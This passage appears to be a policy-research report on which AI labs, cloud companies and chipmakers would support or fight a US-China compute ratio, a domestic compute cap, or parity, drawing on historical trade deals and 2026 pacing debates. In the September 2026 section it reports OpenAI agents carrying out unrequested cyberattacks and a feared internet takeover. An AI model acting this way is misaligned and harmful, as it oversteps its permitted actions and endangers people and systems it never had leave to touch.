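A compute ratio would differ from this agreement, whose 20% target promised American companies more sales and put no limit on what they could make or what their American customers could own. Japan also relied on the United States for its defence and as a market, so Washington had more power over Japan than it has over China today. Chipmakers led the campaign against Japan, but the trade war with China pulled in a "reluctant" industry, according to Bown's *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war*.

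### When companies accept a limit

The table compares the companies' situations. The 1986 agreement has two rows because it affected American and Japanese chipmakers so differently.

| Companies | How they could still earn money | Limits on foreign rivals | What they expected without a deal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shipbuilders, 1927 | Subsidized merchant ships | Yes, but of little benefit | More warship orders | Against |
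| US chemical companies, 1997 | Existing business almost unchanged | Yes | Trade penalties | Mostly for |
| DuPont, 1986–87 | More expensive substitutes | Yes | Stricter rules in the US alone | For |
| US chipmakers, 1986 | More sales in Japan | Yes, on Japanese companies | Continued losses to Japanese rivals | Mostly for |
| Japanese chipmakers, 1986 | Higher prices | Not on South Korean companies | Heavy US duties | Against, but later profited |

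The companies differed most clearly in what they expected if the talks failed. DuPont faced stricter American rules, and the chemical companies faced trade penalties. The shipbuilders faced nothing worse than the limits under discussion, and failed talks probably meant more work for them. This suggests that a company's reaction to a compute ratio would depend heavily on the export rules it expected Washington to impose without one.

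Equal limits on foreign rivals help a company only when those rivals compete for its customers. Such limits mattered to DuPont, which could have lost business to European producers, but not to shipyards that sold to their own country's navy.

Higher prices were the main compensation for DuPont and the Japanese chipmakers. Scarcity let them charge customers more, so neither needed a government payment. A manufacturer can therefore benefit from a limit on quantity if the price rises enough to offset lower sales. Its customers then have reason to object, and they do so more effectively when they are few and large. CFC users were too varied to act together, but three computer companies started a campaign that changed the chip agreement. A handful of cloud companies and labs buy or rent most AI chips, so they could probably organize at least as quickly as the computer companies did.

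DuPont's experience also gives companies a reason to resist even a mild limit. The company had asked for a cap on growth and wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs. Within four years of its 1986 statement, governments had agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and Congress had taxed the extra profits from CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics companies, which were among DuPont's most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

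## Which firms would back a negotiated compute ratio, and which would fight it?

Nvidia would probably back a compute ratio that let it sell more chips to China, and fight one that limited how many chips Americans could buy. Anthropic would probably oppose the extra sales, unless it expected China to get even more chips without a deal. Cloud companies and labs that own their chips might accept a cap on US compute if they could keep their existing chips at no charge, but labs that rent would then pay more.

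No such ratio is under negotiation, so everything in this section is inference. The predictions are based on what each kind of firm buys and sells, and on two older ideas about why countries and companies accept limits.

### Two ideas behind the predictions

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with foreign governments and with their own legislators, officials and companies. He calls the agreements that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

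Disagreement within a country can make an international deal easier to reach. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and President Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise. Putnam found that a minority within each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for, and that the summit helped those minorities win. Chipmakers that want to sell to China could similarly help a president negotiate a compute ratio, even if AI labs objected.

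Putnam also expects that the less a group would lose if talks failed, the fewer agreements it will accept. The American shipbuilders of 1927 fit this pattern. If talks on a compute ratio failed, American AI companies would remain under export rules that Trump could loosen or Congress could tighten.

A company may welcome a rule that costs it money, as Salop and Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). If the rule costs its competitors more, they produce less, and the company can raise its price or take their customers. It gains as long as its price rises by more than its average cost. An industry-wide wage agreement, for example, can help a highly automated company whose competitors employ more people.

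A textbook model gives an idea of how large the difference has to be. Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls by $1 for each extra unit they produce between them. Firm A's profit is then

profit of A = (a − 2c_A + c_B)² / 9

where a is the price at which nobody would buy, and c_A and c_B are the two firms' costs per unit. A rule that adds $1 to A's costs takes 2 off the sum in brackets, so A gains only if the rule adds more than $2 to B's costs.

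Companies sometimes discover such an advantage late. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard was much harder on its competitors' old gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

American AI companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese firms. A cap on US compute would help Chinese companies against all of them, but Google could still benefit if the cap hurt OpenAI much more than it hurt Google.

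### What each kind of firm stands to gain or lose

Governments can reach the same ratio by selling China more chips, by sending it chips that Americans would have bought, or by capping US compute. The table assumes a ratio of 8 to 1, a little below today's, and no special treatment for any firm. The cap freezes US compute at today's level. A dash means the firm doesn't need to buy AI chips.

| Route | Firms | Sales | Access to scarce chips | Standing against Chinese rivals | Likely position |
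|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sales to China | Chip designers | Up | – | Stronger | For |
| More sales to China | Equipment makers | Up slightly | – | Little change | Mildly for |
| More sales to China | Cloud companies | Little change | Same | Weaker | Mildly against |
| More sales to China | Labs that rent | Down slightly | Same | Weaker | Against |
| More sales to China | Labs that own chips | Down slightly | Same | Weaker | Mildly against |
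| Diversion from US buyers | Chip designers | Same volume, less profit | – | Stronger | Mildly against |
| Diversion from US buyers | Equipment makers | Same | – | Little change | Neutral |
| Diversion from US buyers | Cloud companies | Down | Worse | Weaker | Against |
| Diversion from US buyers | Labs that rent | Down | Much worse | Weaker | Strongly against |
| Diversion from US buyers | Labs that own chips | Down slightly | Worse for new chips | Weaker | Against |
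| Freeze on US compute | Chip designers | Down sharply | – | Weaker | Strongly against |
| Freeze on US compute | Equipment makers | Down | – | Little change | Against |
| Freeze on US compute | Cloud companies | Growth stops, prices rise | Keep what they have | Weaker | Against, unless quotas are free |
| Freeze on US compute | Labs that rent | Growth slows | Pay more for less | Weaker | Against |
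| Freeze on US compute | Labs that own chips | Growth slows | Keep what they have | Weaker | Against, unless quotas are free |

### Selling China more chips

China would need about 500,000 H200s to reach a compute ratio of 8 to 1. Those chips would cost $15 billion, less than two weeks of Nvidia's revenue. BIS has already approved more chips than that, so a deal that limited sales to that number could leave Nvidia selling less than it expects to under the present rules.

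The ratio is worth much more to Nvidia if China's allowance grows with US compute. American companies may install the equivalent of 12 million H100s in 2026, which at 8 to 1 would let China add 1.5 million. Huawei's forecast output would cover 140,000 to 365,000 of these. Nvidia could fill the rest with H200s worth $34 billion to $41 billion a year, although smuggled and rented chips would use up some of that room. This is less than the $50 billion Huang estimated for the Chinese market, but an agreement between governments would be harder for Washington to reverse than a licence.

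Beijing would still decide how much of this business Nvidia got. If the deal limits China's total compute, every chip Huawei makes leaves less room for American chips. Nvidia might therefore ask for a guaranteed share of the market, as American chipmakers did in Japan in 1986.

The labs would lose less of their lead at a US-to-China compute ratio of 8 to 1 than their opposition to chip sales suggests. If China's compute triples every year and training the same model takes a quarter as much compute each year, a ratio of 10 to 1 gives the US a lead of about 11 months, and 8 to 1 gives it about 10. At 2 to 1, the lead would shrink to about three months.

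Anthropic wants to sell China no AI chips, so it would probably object even to a ratio of 8 to 1. But Phillips-Robins and Tan think the January rule could let China buy as many as 2 million H200s, and a firm limit of 8 to 1 might be stricter. Anthropic would have reason to prefer the deal if it expected the government to keep licensing sales. Meta and xAI have stayed silent about chip sales so far and would probably stay silent about a ratio too.

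Cloud companies would face stronger competition from Alibaba. An exemption for their foreign data centres, like the one in the GAIN AI Act, might persuade some of them to support a ratio. Equipment makers would gain if TSMC expanded to meet Chinese demand, but would lose some of that gain if China built fewer factories of its own.

Reaching 2 to 1 this way would take about 8 million H200s, or roughly half of the computing power that American chipmakers are expected to produce in 2026. The chipmakers could not add that much output quickly, so they would have to divert many of the chips from American customers.

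### Taking chips from American buyers

Diverting chips to China would anger Nvidia's best customers and give Nvidia little in return. Nvidia would sell the same number of chips, but at a ratio of 8 to 1 about 440,000 would go to China, and it would owe Washington's 25% charge on them, or $3.3 billion. American buyers might switch to the chips that Google and Amazon design. Nvidia could gain if it charged Chinese customers the high prices they pay on the unofficial market, but it says it has not managed to pass on even the 25% charge.

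American companies would have about 2% less compute than otherwise at a ratio of 8 to 1, and 27% less at 2 to 1. Labs that rent compute would probably fight diversion hardest, because a cloud company with its own lab could serve its own researchers first and raise prices for everyone else, and Google could fall back on its own chips.

This is also the least likely route, because the January rule forbids it and AI OVERWATCH would too.

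### Freezing US compute

Suppose Washington froze US compute at the equivalent of 20 million H100s until the ratio of US to Chinese compute fell to 8 to 1. The freeze might last only about ten weeks if China's compute kept tripling every year, but one to four years if China could add only Huawei's chips.

During the freeze, American companies could buy chips only to replace old ones. If chips last five years, they would need the equivalent of 4 million H100s a year, a third of what they are installing now. Assuming American data centres take three quarters of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would lose about $230 billion a year in sales, half its revenue. If chips last only three years, it would lose about $150 billion a year. Buyers in other countries might take some of the unsold chips, since Nvidia says it cannot meet demand today.

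The same ratio could bring American chipmakers up to $41 billion a year or cost Nvidia several times that, depending on how the governments reached it. Nvidia could therefore support a loose ratio (one that lets China have many more chips) and still oppose a freeze at the same ratio.

Equipment makers would lose orders from TSMC, though they also sell machines for making phone chips, memory and much else. They might benefit by arguing for looser limits on selling machines to China, since American companies would want the freeze to end and it would end sooner if China could make more chips.

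The labs would divide according to whether they own or rent their chips. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as coastal property. A freeze on compute would make existing chips more valuable, because nobody could add to the total. That would help xAI, which owns a large fleet, and hurt labs that have to rent. But xAI also wants to grow, and it might value growth more than the gain on its existing chips.

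Foreign competition would also affect firms' positions. Genovese (2019) argues that heavily polluting sectors are more likely to oppose climate agreements when they are exposed to trade, because their firms find it harder to absorb the cost. By the same reasoning, labs that compete worldwide with cheap Chinese models would resist a freeze more than cloud companies with mostly American customers would.

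### How the details could change a firm's mind

A ratio could limit only China, or it could also stop the United States from pulling further ahead. If it bound both countries, Beijing could slow American AI by refusing to buy American chips. Under a ratio of 8 to 1, for example, China would then add only what Huawei made, and American companies could add only eight times that, the equivalent of 1.1 million to 2.9 million H100s a year. They are now adding about 12 million. Nearly every American firm would oppose such a deal, unless the chips China was free to buy counted towards its total whether or not it bought them.

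If Washington capped US compute, it would have to decide who could own the permitted chips. A hypothetical cloud company might rent out a chip for $2 an hour, with costs of $1.50. If the cap created a shortage that pushed the rent up to $3, a free quota for the chips the company already has would triple its profit from $0.50 an hour to $1.50. If the government auctioned the quotas instead, companies would bid up to $1.50 an hour for them, and nearly all the profit would go to the Treasury.

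Salop and Scheffman found that a rule can raise a whole industry's profits even if it costs every firm the same. This can happen when newcomers can't easily enter, customers have few alternatives, and the rule adds more to the cost of extra output than to average costs. Free quotas come close to this case, because they make it expensive to add a chip but not to keep one. Europe gave major companies free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008, and *Market responses to global governance* argues that companies treated this leniently at home can profit from international agreements that help preserve that treatment.

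Free quotas would make cloud companies and labs that own chips more willing to accept a cap. Renters and startups would have more reason to fight the cap, and might prefer an auction, which would at least let them bid on equal terms. Nvidia would gain from neither free quotas nor an auction, since the shortage would raise the rent on chips but not their sale price. It would do better under a limit on production, which would let it charge more for each chip, as Japanese chipmakers did after 1986.

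Which chips count would also matter. If the cap covered only chips inside the United States, American companies could build data centres in Canada and Nvidia could keep selling to them. China would have little reason to accept such a cap.

A limit on training alone would hurt the chip industry less. Companies could keep buying chips to run existing models, so Nvidia and the cloud companies would keep much of their business. The labs would bear most of the burden. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose would require new models to use less training compute than some existing ones. Labs with the best models when the treaty began would probably stay ahead for a while, because the others could not catch up by doing a bigger training run. The leading labs might therefore be less opposed to the limit than those behind them.

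Every lab would want the limit to bind its foreign competitors as well. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a company somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Strong verification would worry the labs because inspectors might learn their methods, and Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak. Weak verification might worry them more, because China could hide chips. Suppose China declared the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, as an 8 to 1 ratio would allow, but hid another 660,000, the estimated number of smuggled chips. The real ratio would be about 6 to 1. Anthropic has complained about smuggling so often that it would be unlikely to accept a deal without inspections. Labs might tolerate inspections if they could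 help write the rules, as American chemical companies did.

Nvidia has reason to oppose inspections, which would show where its chips had gone and could embarrass the company, but it also has reason to support them, because they could make Washington more willing to allow sales.

### Could opponents block a deal in Washington?

The number of votes opponents need depends on the deal's legal form. A president can submit it to the Senate as a treaty or make an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate's approval. Existing export law lets a president license chip exports, but it does not obviously let a president limit how many chips an American company owns at home, so a cap would probably need a new law.

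| Form of deal | What supporters need | What opponents need |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 of 100 senators | 34 senators |
| Executive agreement to sell more chips | No vote | A new law, with two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoes it |
| Executive agreement with a cap on US compute | A new law, which usually takes 60 senators | 41 senators |

An example adapted from Putnam shows how much the two-thirds rule matters. Suppose 45 senators would accept a ratio only if it were reached through sales, 45 only if it were reached through a cap, and 10 either way. Each version would have 55 votes, enough for a simple majority but short of the 67 a treaty needs.

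Chipmakers might struggle to win the 34 senators needed to block a treaty on their own, given how badly Nvidia has done in recent open votes. But most cloud companies and labs would join them in lobbying against a freeze. Anthropic and the conservative groups that support the current chip bills would oppose a deal to sell more chips.

Those opponents could use the defence bill to undo an executive agreement. AI OVERWATCH would keep Blackwell chips out of any deal for at least 18 months. The SCALE Act, which requires a ratio of 20 to 1, would rule out an agreement at 8 to 1. A later president could also abandon the agreement, so chipmakers would be wise not to build factories that depend on it.

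Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks a promise because it cannot get approval at home. If Beijing expected Congress to reject a cap, it would offer little in return for an American promise to adopt one.

A deal might not get as far as Congress. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology. That seems to rule out a cap under this administration, though perhaps not a deal about sales. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that officials disagree about sales too, and describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenging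 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room in November.

A president who wanted an agreement could offer the companies something for their support. *The Ratification Premium* notes that even democratic leaders can get around limits at home by making deals with other elites. Trump could drop the 25% charge for Nvidia, exempt cloud companies' foreign data centres from some licences and promise the labs strict inspections. American industry would be most likely to back the package if the ratio stayed near today's and only China faced a limit. Beijing has the least reason to accept that version, because it would be promising to stay far behind in return for chips it has mostly kept out so far.

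### What would prove these predictions wrong?

A company's first reaction to a deal may not last. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) describes how firms can move from opposing a regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking, as DuPont did on CFCs. Public statements can also mislead, because a company can safely praise a deal it expects to fail. Internal documents and detailed requests to negotiators would be better evidence of its position.

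- Chip designers: Nvidia might oppose a ratio that let it sell more than the present rules do. That would suggest it rejects any ceiling on its sales, which would be surprising, since it welcomed the January rule and its volume limit. If Nvidia accepted a freeze, it would probably be because it expected to sell the chips in other countries.
- Equipment makers: heavy lobbying by ASML or Applied Materials would mean that they have more at stake than predicted, perhaps because AI chips account for a larger share of their orders in China than outsiders realize.
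- Cloud companies: Microsoft or Amazon might reject a cap even with free quotas. They would then be putting future growth ahead of higher rents, which is quite possible given how fast they have been building. The prediction that free quotas would win them over is one of the least certain here.
- Labs that rent: Anthropic might support extra sales to China even if it expected tighter controls without a deal. That would contradict nearly everything it has said since 2025. If it backed a freeze that raised its own costs, that would be good evidence that its safety concerns outweigh its commercial interests.
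- Labs that own chips: Meta or xAI might campaign openly against sales to China, which would mean that fear of offending Nvidia does not explain their silence. If either opposed a freeze that let it keep its chips for free, ownership would matter less than predicted.

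## Would firms fight a cap at home harder than parity with China?

Most firms would probably fight a cap at home harder than parity with China. A legal cap on American compute would reduce Nvidia's orders and limit growth that cloud companies and labs have already committed to pay for. If China reached parity by buying more chips, American firms would keep everything they own, and Nvidia would gain a huge customer. Anthropic is the most likely exception, because it has accepted some rules at home and has campaigned harder than any other lab to keep the US lead.

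Neither government has proposed a cap or parity, so this answer is inferred from smaller disputes. It compares firms' statements, spending and lawsuits over proposed limits at home with what they did when the US lead was at stake.

How hard firms would fight depends largely on the kind of limit. By December 2026, the leaders of several labs had endorsed rules on how fast they develop models. No large AI company is known to have accepted a cap on how many chips it may own.

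### Slower models or fewer chips

Suppose a lab has 1 million chips. A law that makes it wait before using a new model in its research would delay a product, but the lab could keep using the chips to serve customers and buy another million next year. A law that caps it at 1 million chips would let it develop models as fast as before, but it couldn't serve many more customers, which would limit its revenue and Nvidia's.

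*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes something in between. Larsen and Dean, who work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would limit the share of a lab's compute that goes into making models more capable, and have auditors check it. The lab would keep all its chips, and Nvidia would not lose orders. In their example, the share spent on making models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

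"Pacing" has become the usual word for slowing AI without stopping it, and it can refer to any of these rules. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that each type of rule would have its own supporters and opponents, and that endorsing pacing is much easier than defending a particular way to do it. A chief executive's support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of whether they would support a cap on chips.

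### The employees' letter

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI together, Quartz (2026) reported. Its main condition for a pause was that companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

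Employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on July 28, with 1,134 signatures at first and 1,171 later. They wrote that labs might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

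The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

Signing required little of the companies, because the letter didn't call for anyone to slow down yet. Companies might refuse to slow down alone because, as the employees wrote, each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to. Pressure from other American labs gives a company reason to want a rule that binds them all, and Congress could pass one without China. An international deal is needed only to address pressure from China.

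### Who endorsed a slowdown in September

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Labs in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that labs could pace progress without giving up the US lead.

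*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the three other biggest labs endorsed the general idea within nine hours. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026).

| Leader | Position in September 2026 | Conditions and reservations |
|---|---|---|
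| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the growth of AI's abilities | Democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None known |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Progress should stay rapid |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei's direction is correct | "The details need working through" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown | – |

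Musk's endorsement was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Altman accepted that safety measures would have significant costs, but wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", ABC News reported.

Nvidia is not known to have endorsed the plan. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to use rules against competitors.

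President Trump also resisted. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The White House later moved somewhat closer to the labs. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

### The antitrust problem

Labs have a reason to be careful about slowing down together, since companies that agree to offer customers less can break competition law. Within ten days of Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI in a way that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

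Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). A law that set the same speed limit for every lab would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs would be following the law rather than an agreement with one another.

The legal risk doesn't stop a lab from slowing down on its own. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in letting in outside evaluators.

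### What Anthropic has done alone

On November 30, Amodei announced two voluntary delays. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each leading model before using it in research to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

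Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", for models with significantly greater abilities than earlier ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could extend the wait. During it, a lab could not use the new model to improve future models, but research with older models would continue. Labs could also still train models and buy chips, although some reports call the proposal a pause.

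Several forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the wait has limited effect because labs' older models are only slightly worse than the new one.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | 2–4 weeks (Lifland); 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
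| 60-day wait | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2–5 months (Lifland) |
| Cap of 15% on the share of compute for improving models | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

These figures measure delays to different milestones, such as fully automated AI research or superintelligence. They are also not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. But they suggest that Anthropic's voluntary steps have set it back only slightly so far. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", while Lifland thinks even the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it.

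In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On the figures above, a 60-day wait would delay progress by about four months, or between a third and two thirds of that lead, while the 15% cap would delay it by a year and use up the whole lead. By Amodei's rule, American companies could accept the wait on their own, but could accept the cap only if China slowed down too.

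China might slow down somewhat anyway. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. The US lead would then shrink by less than the full delay.

### Amodei's terms for a full pause

In December, Amodei said he would support a complete pause only under a verifiable global agreement that included China, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO backs global AI pause if China agrees* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) also reports that he warned against the United States stopping alone.

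Amodei is less keen on a pause than these reports suggest. A week earlier he had called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last. He preferred a mix of national regulation, chip export controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards, which he thought could gain one or two years for safety research in an optimistic case.

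*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that his September essay ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

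The comparison brings Amodei close to arguing for a cap on hardware, since chips, like missiles, can be counted. But he used it to argue for a limit on speed. He is not known to have applied it to chips or said what compute ratio he would accept if both countries had a cap.

### When a freeze at home would lead to parity

A cap at home and parity with China can turn out to be the same thing. Suppose the United States freezes its compute at ten times China's, and China's compute keeps tripling every year. China reaches parity after t years, where

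3^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

If the US froze its computing power and China could add only Huawei's chips, China would need about 30 years to catch up, even if Huawei's yearly output matched the top of the forecast range for 2026. So a firm that fears Chinese parity should oppose an American freeze if China can keep buying, smuggling and renting foreign chips, but could accept one if China can't.

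This may explain why Amodei asks for limits at home and abroad together. The third step of his plan is to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei paired his domestic proposals with support for the three chip bills before Congress.

If both countries froze their compute at today's levels, the US lead might grow. By the same rough calculation as before, a Chinese lab with a tenth of the compute would need about 20 months to match an American model, compared with 11 months if its compute kept tripling. A company that cared only about the lead would prefer this freeze to the present situation, and much prefer it to parity.

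AI companies also care about growth, which a mutual freeze would stop. Their reaction to one would be a good test of whether they value growth more than the US lead over China.

### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a November 2026 securities filing, Fortune reported. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to bring in the amount it has committed.

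Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing fast, and it can't serve many more customers without more compute. Under a waiting period, it could keep adding both. Under a cap, it might owe money for data centres it wasn't allowed to fill, unless its contracts released it. It also had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A cap would make compute scarcer and such contracts more expensive.

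The commitments also affect companies that the cap would never cover. Much of the $895 billion will presumably go to cloud companies, which will spend part of it on chips. If a cap let Anthropic cancel its commitments, its suppliers would lose the business.

The contrast between a freeze and parity is greatest for Nvidia. Raising China to parity would take about $540 billion of H200s, or $108 billion a year if Nvidia delivered them over five years. A freeze on US compute would cost Nvidia an estimated $150 billion to $230 billion a year in lost sales. The gap between the two outcomes is about $260 billion to $340 billion a year, well over half of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly pace. Nvidia would discount the gain from parity heavily, because Beijing has been reluctant to let in even the chips China can already buy, but the loss from a freeze would be enough on its own to make Nvidia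 oppose a freeze more than parity.

### What firms have spent and sued over

Firms have fought much milder rules than a cap. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, partly because they affect national security and America's lead in AI. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

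The fight then moved into elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first to fund Leading the Future, a group of political committees formed in August 2025. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants a single national policy in place of state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Meta set up its own committees to support candidates in state elections.

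On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The group also backs export controls on AI chips, so the donation served both of Anthropic's aims.

Leading the Future's $125 million is about 25 times what Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and no political committee of that size is known to have formed mainly to fight over chip sales to China. This suggests that part of the industry cares more about rules at home, but the gap may also reflect who makes the rules. State legislatures and Congress write AI safety laws, so elections greatly affect those laws, whereas a president can license chip exports alone, and Nvidia could talk to him directly.

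The lawsuits also concern domestic rules. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. AI labs have no obvious grounds for suing over another company's exports, so the lack of such lawsuits is not evidence that the labs are comfortable with those exports.

The strictest limits so far came from Washington. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the government forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Both companies complied, and both endorsed the employees' letter at the end of July. But these limits on releasing models were brief and selective, far short of a permanent limit on chips.

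### Data-centre moratoriums

The idea closest to a cap on chips is a moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in December 2025. Berkowitz reported that by September 2026 Sanders also wanted to force a pause in AI development and outlaw the most advanced AI. A moratorium would limit growth in the same way as a cap, but more loosely, since companies could put better chips into existing buildings or build abroad.

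No large AI company is known to have supported a cap at home. Amodei's five principles for federal law cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing frontier development. His outline is not known to include any limit on chips or data centres. Lifland says the AI Futures Project also disagrees with Amodei about capping the compute that labs use for AI research. Amodei puts more weight on letting the government block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities.

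Berkowitz suggests that labs endorsed slower development in September partly because data centres were unpopular and a harsher law was possible. Like DuPont, the labs may have preferred a limit they could help design to one they could not. If so, a serious attempt to pass a moratorium would make them more willing to accept rules on the speed of development, and perhaps on how they divide their compute, but no more supportive of a cap.

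### Which limit would each firm fight hardest?

The table compares three cases. In the first, the United States freezes its compute alone. In the second, both countries freeze at today's levels, leaving the United States with ten times as much compute as China. In the third, China reaches parity by buying chips, and American firms face no cap. All the entries are inferences.

| Firms | US freeze alone | Freeze in both countries | Parity through sales | Would probably fight hardest |
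|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | Large loss of sales | Largest loss, because sales to China stop too | Large gain | Freeze in both countries |
| Equipment makers | Fewer orders | Fewer orders in both countries | More orders | Freeze in both countries |
| Cloud companies | Growth stops and rents rise | The same, with Chinese rivals frozen too | Stronger Chinese rivals | US freeze alone |
| OpenAI | Pays more, and China catches up | Pays more, but keeps its lead | Loses its lead | US freeze alone |
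| Anthropic | Pays more, and China catches up | Pays more, but keeps its lead | Loses its lead | US freeze alone or parity |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | Growth stops, and China catches up | Growth stops, but they keep their lead | Lose their lead | US freeze alone |

Nvidia is the easiest to predict. It would probably fight either freeze much harder than parity, because its income depends on how many chips it sells and it has argued for selling more to China. Equipment makers have the same interest on a smaller scale.

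Cloud companies would probably oppose a freeze at home more than parity with China, because stronger competition from Alibaba would hurt them less, and more slowly, than a ban on expanding. Free quotas could change their minds by raising the rents they earn on the chips they already have.

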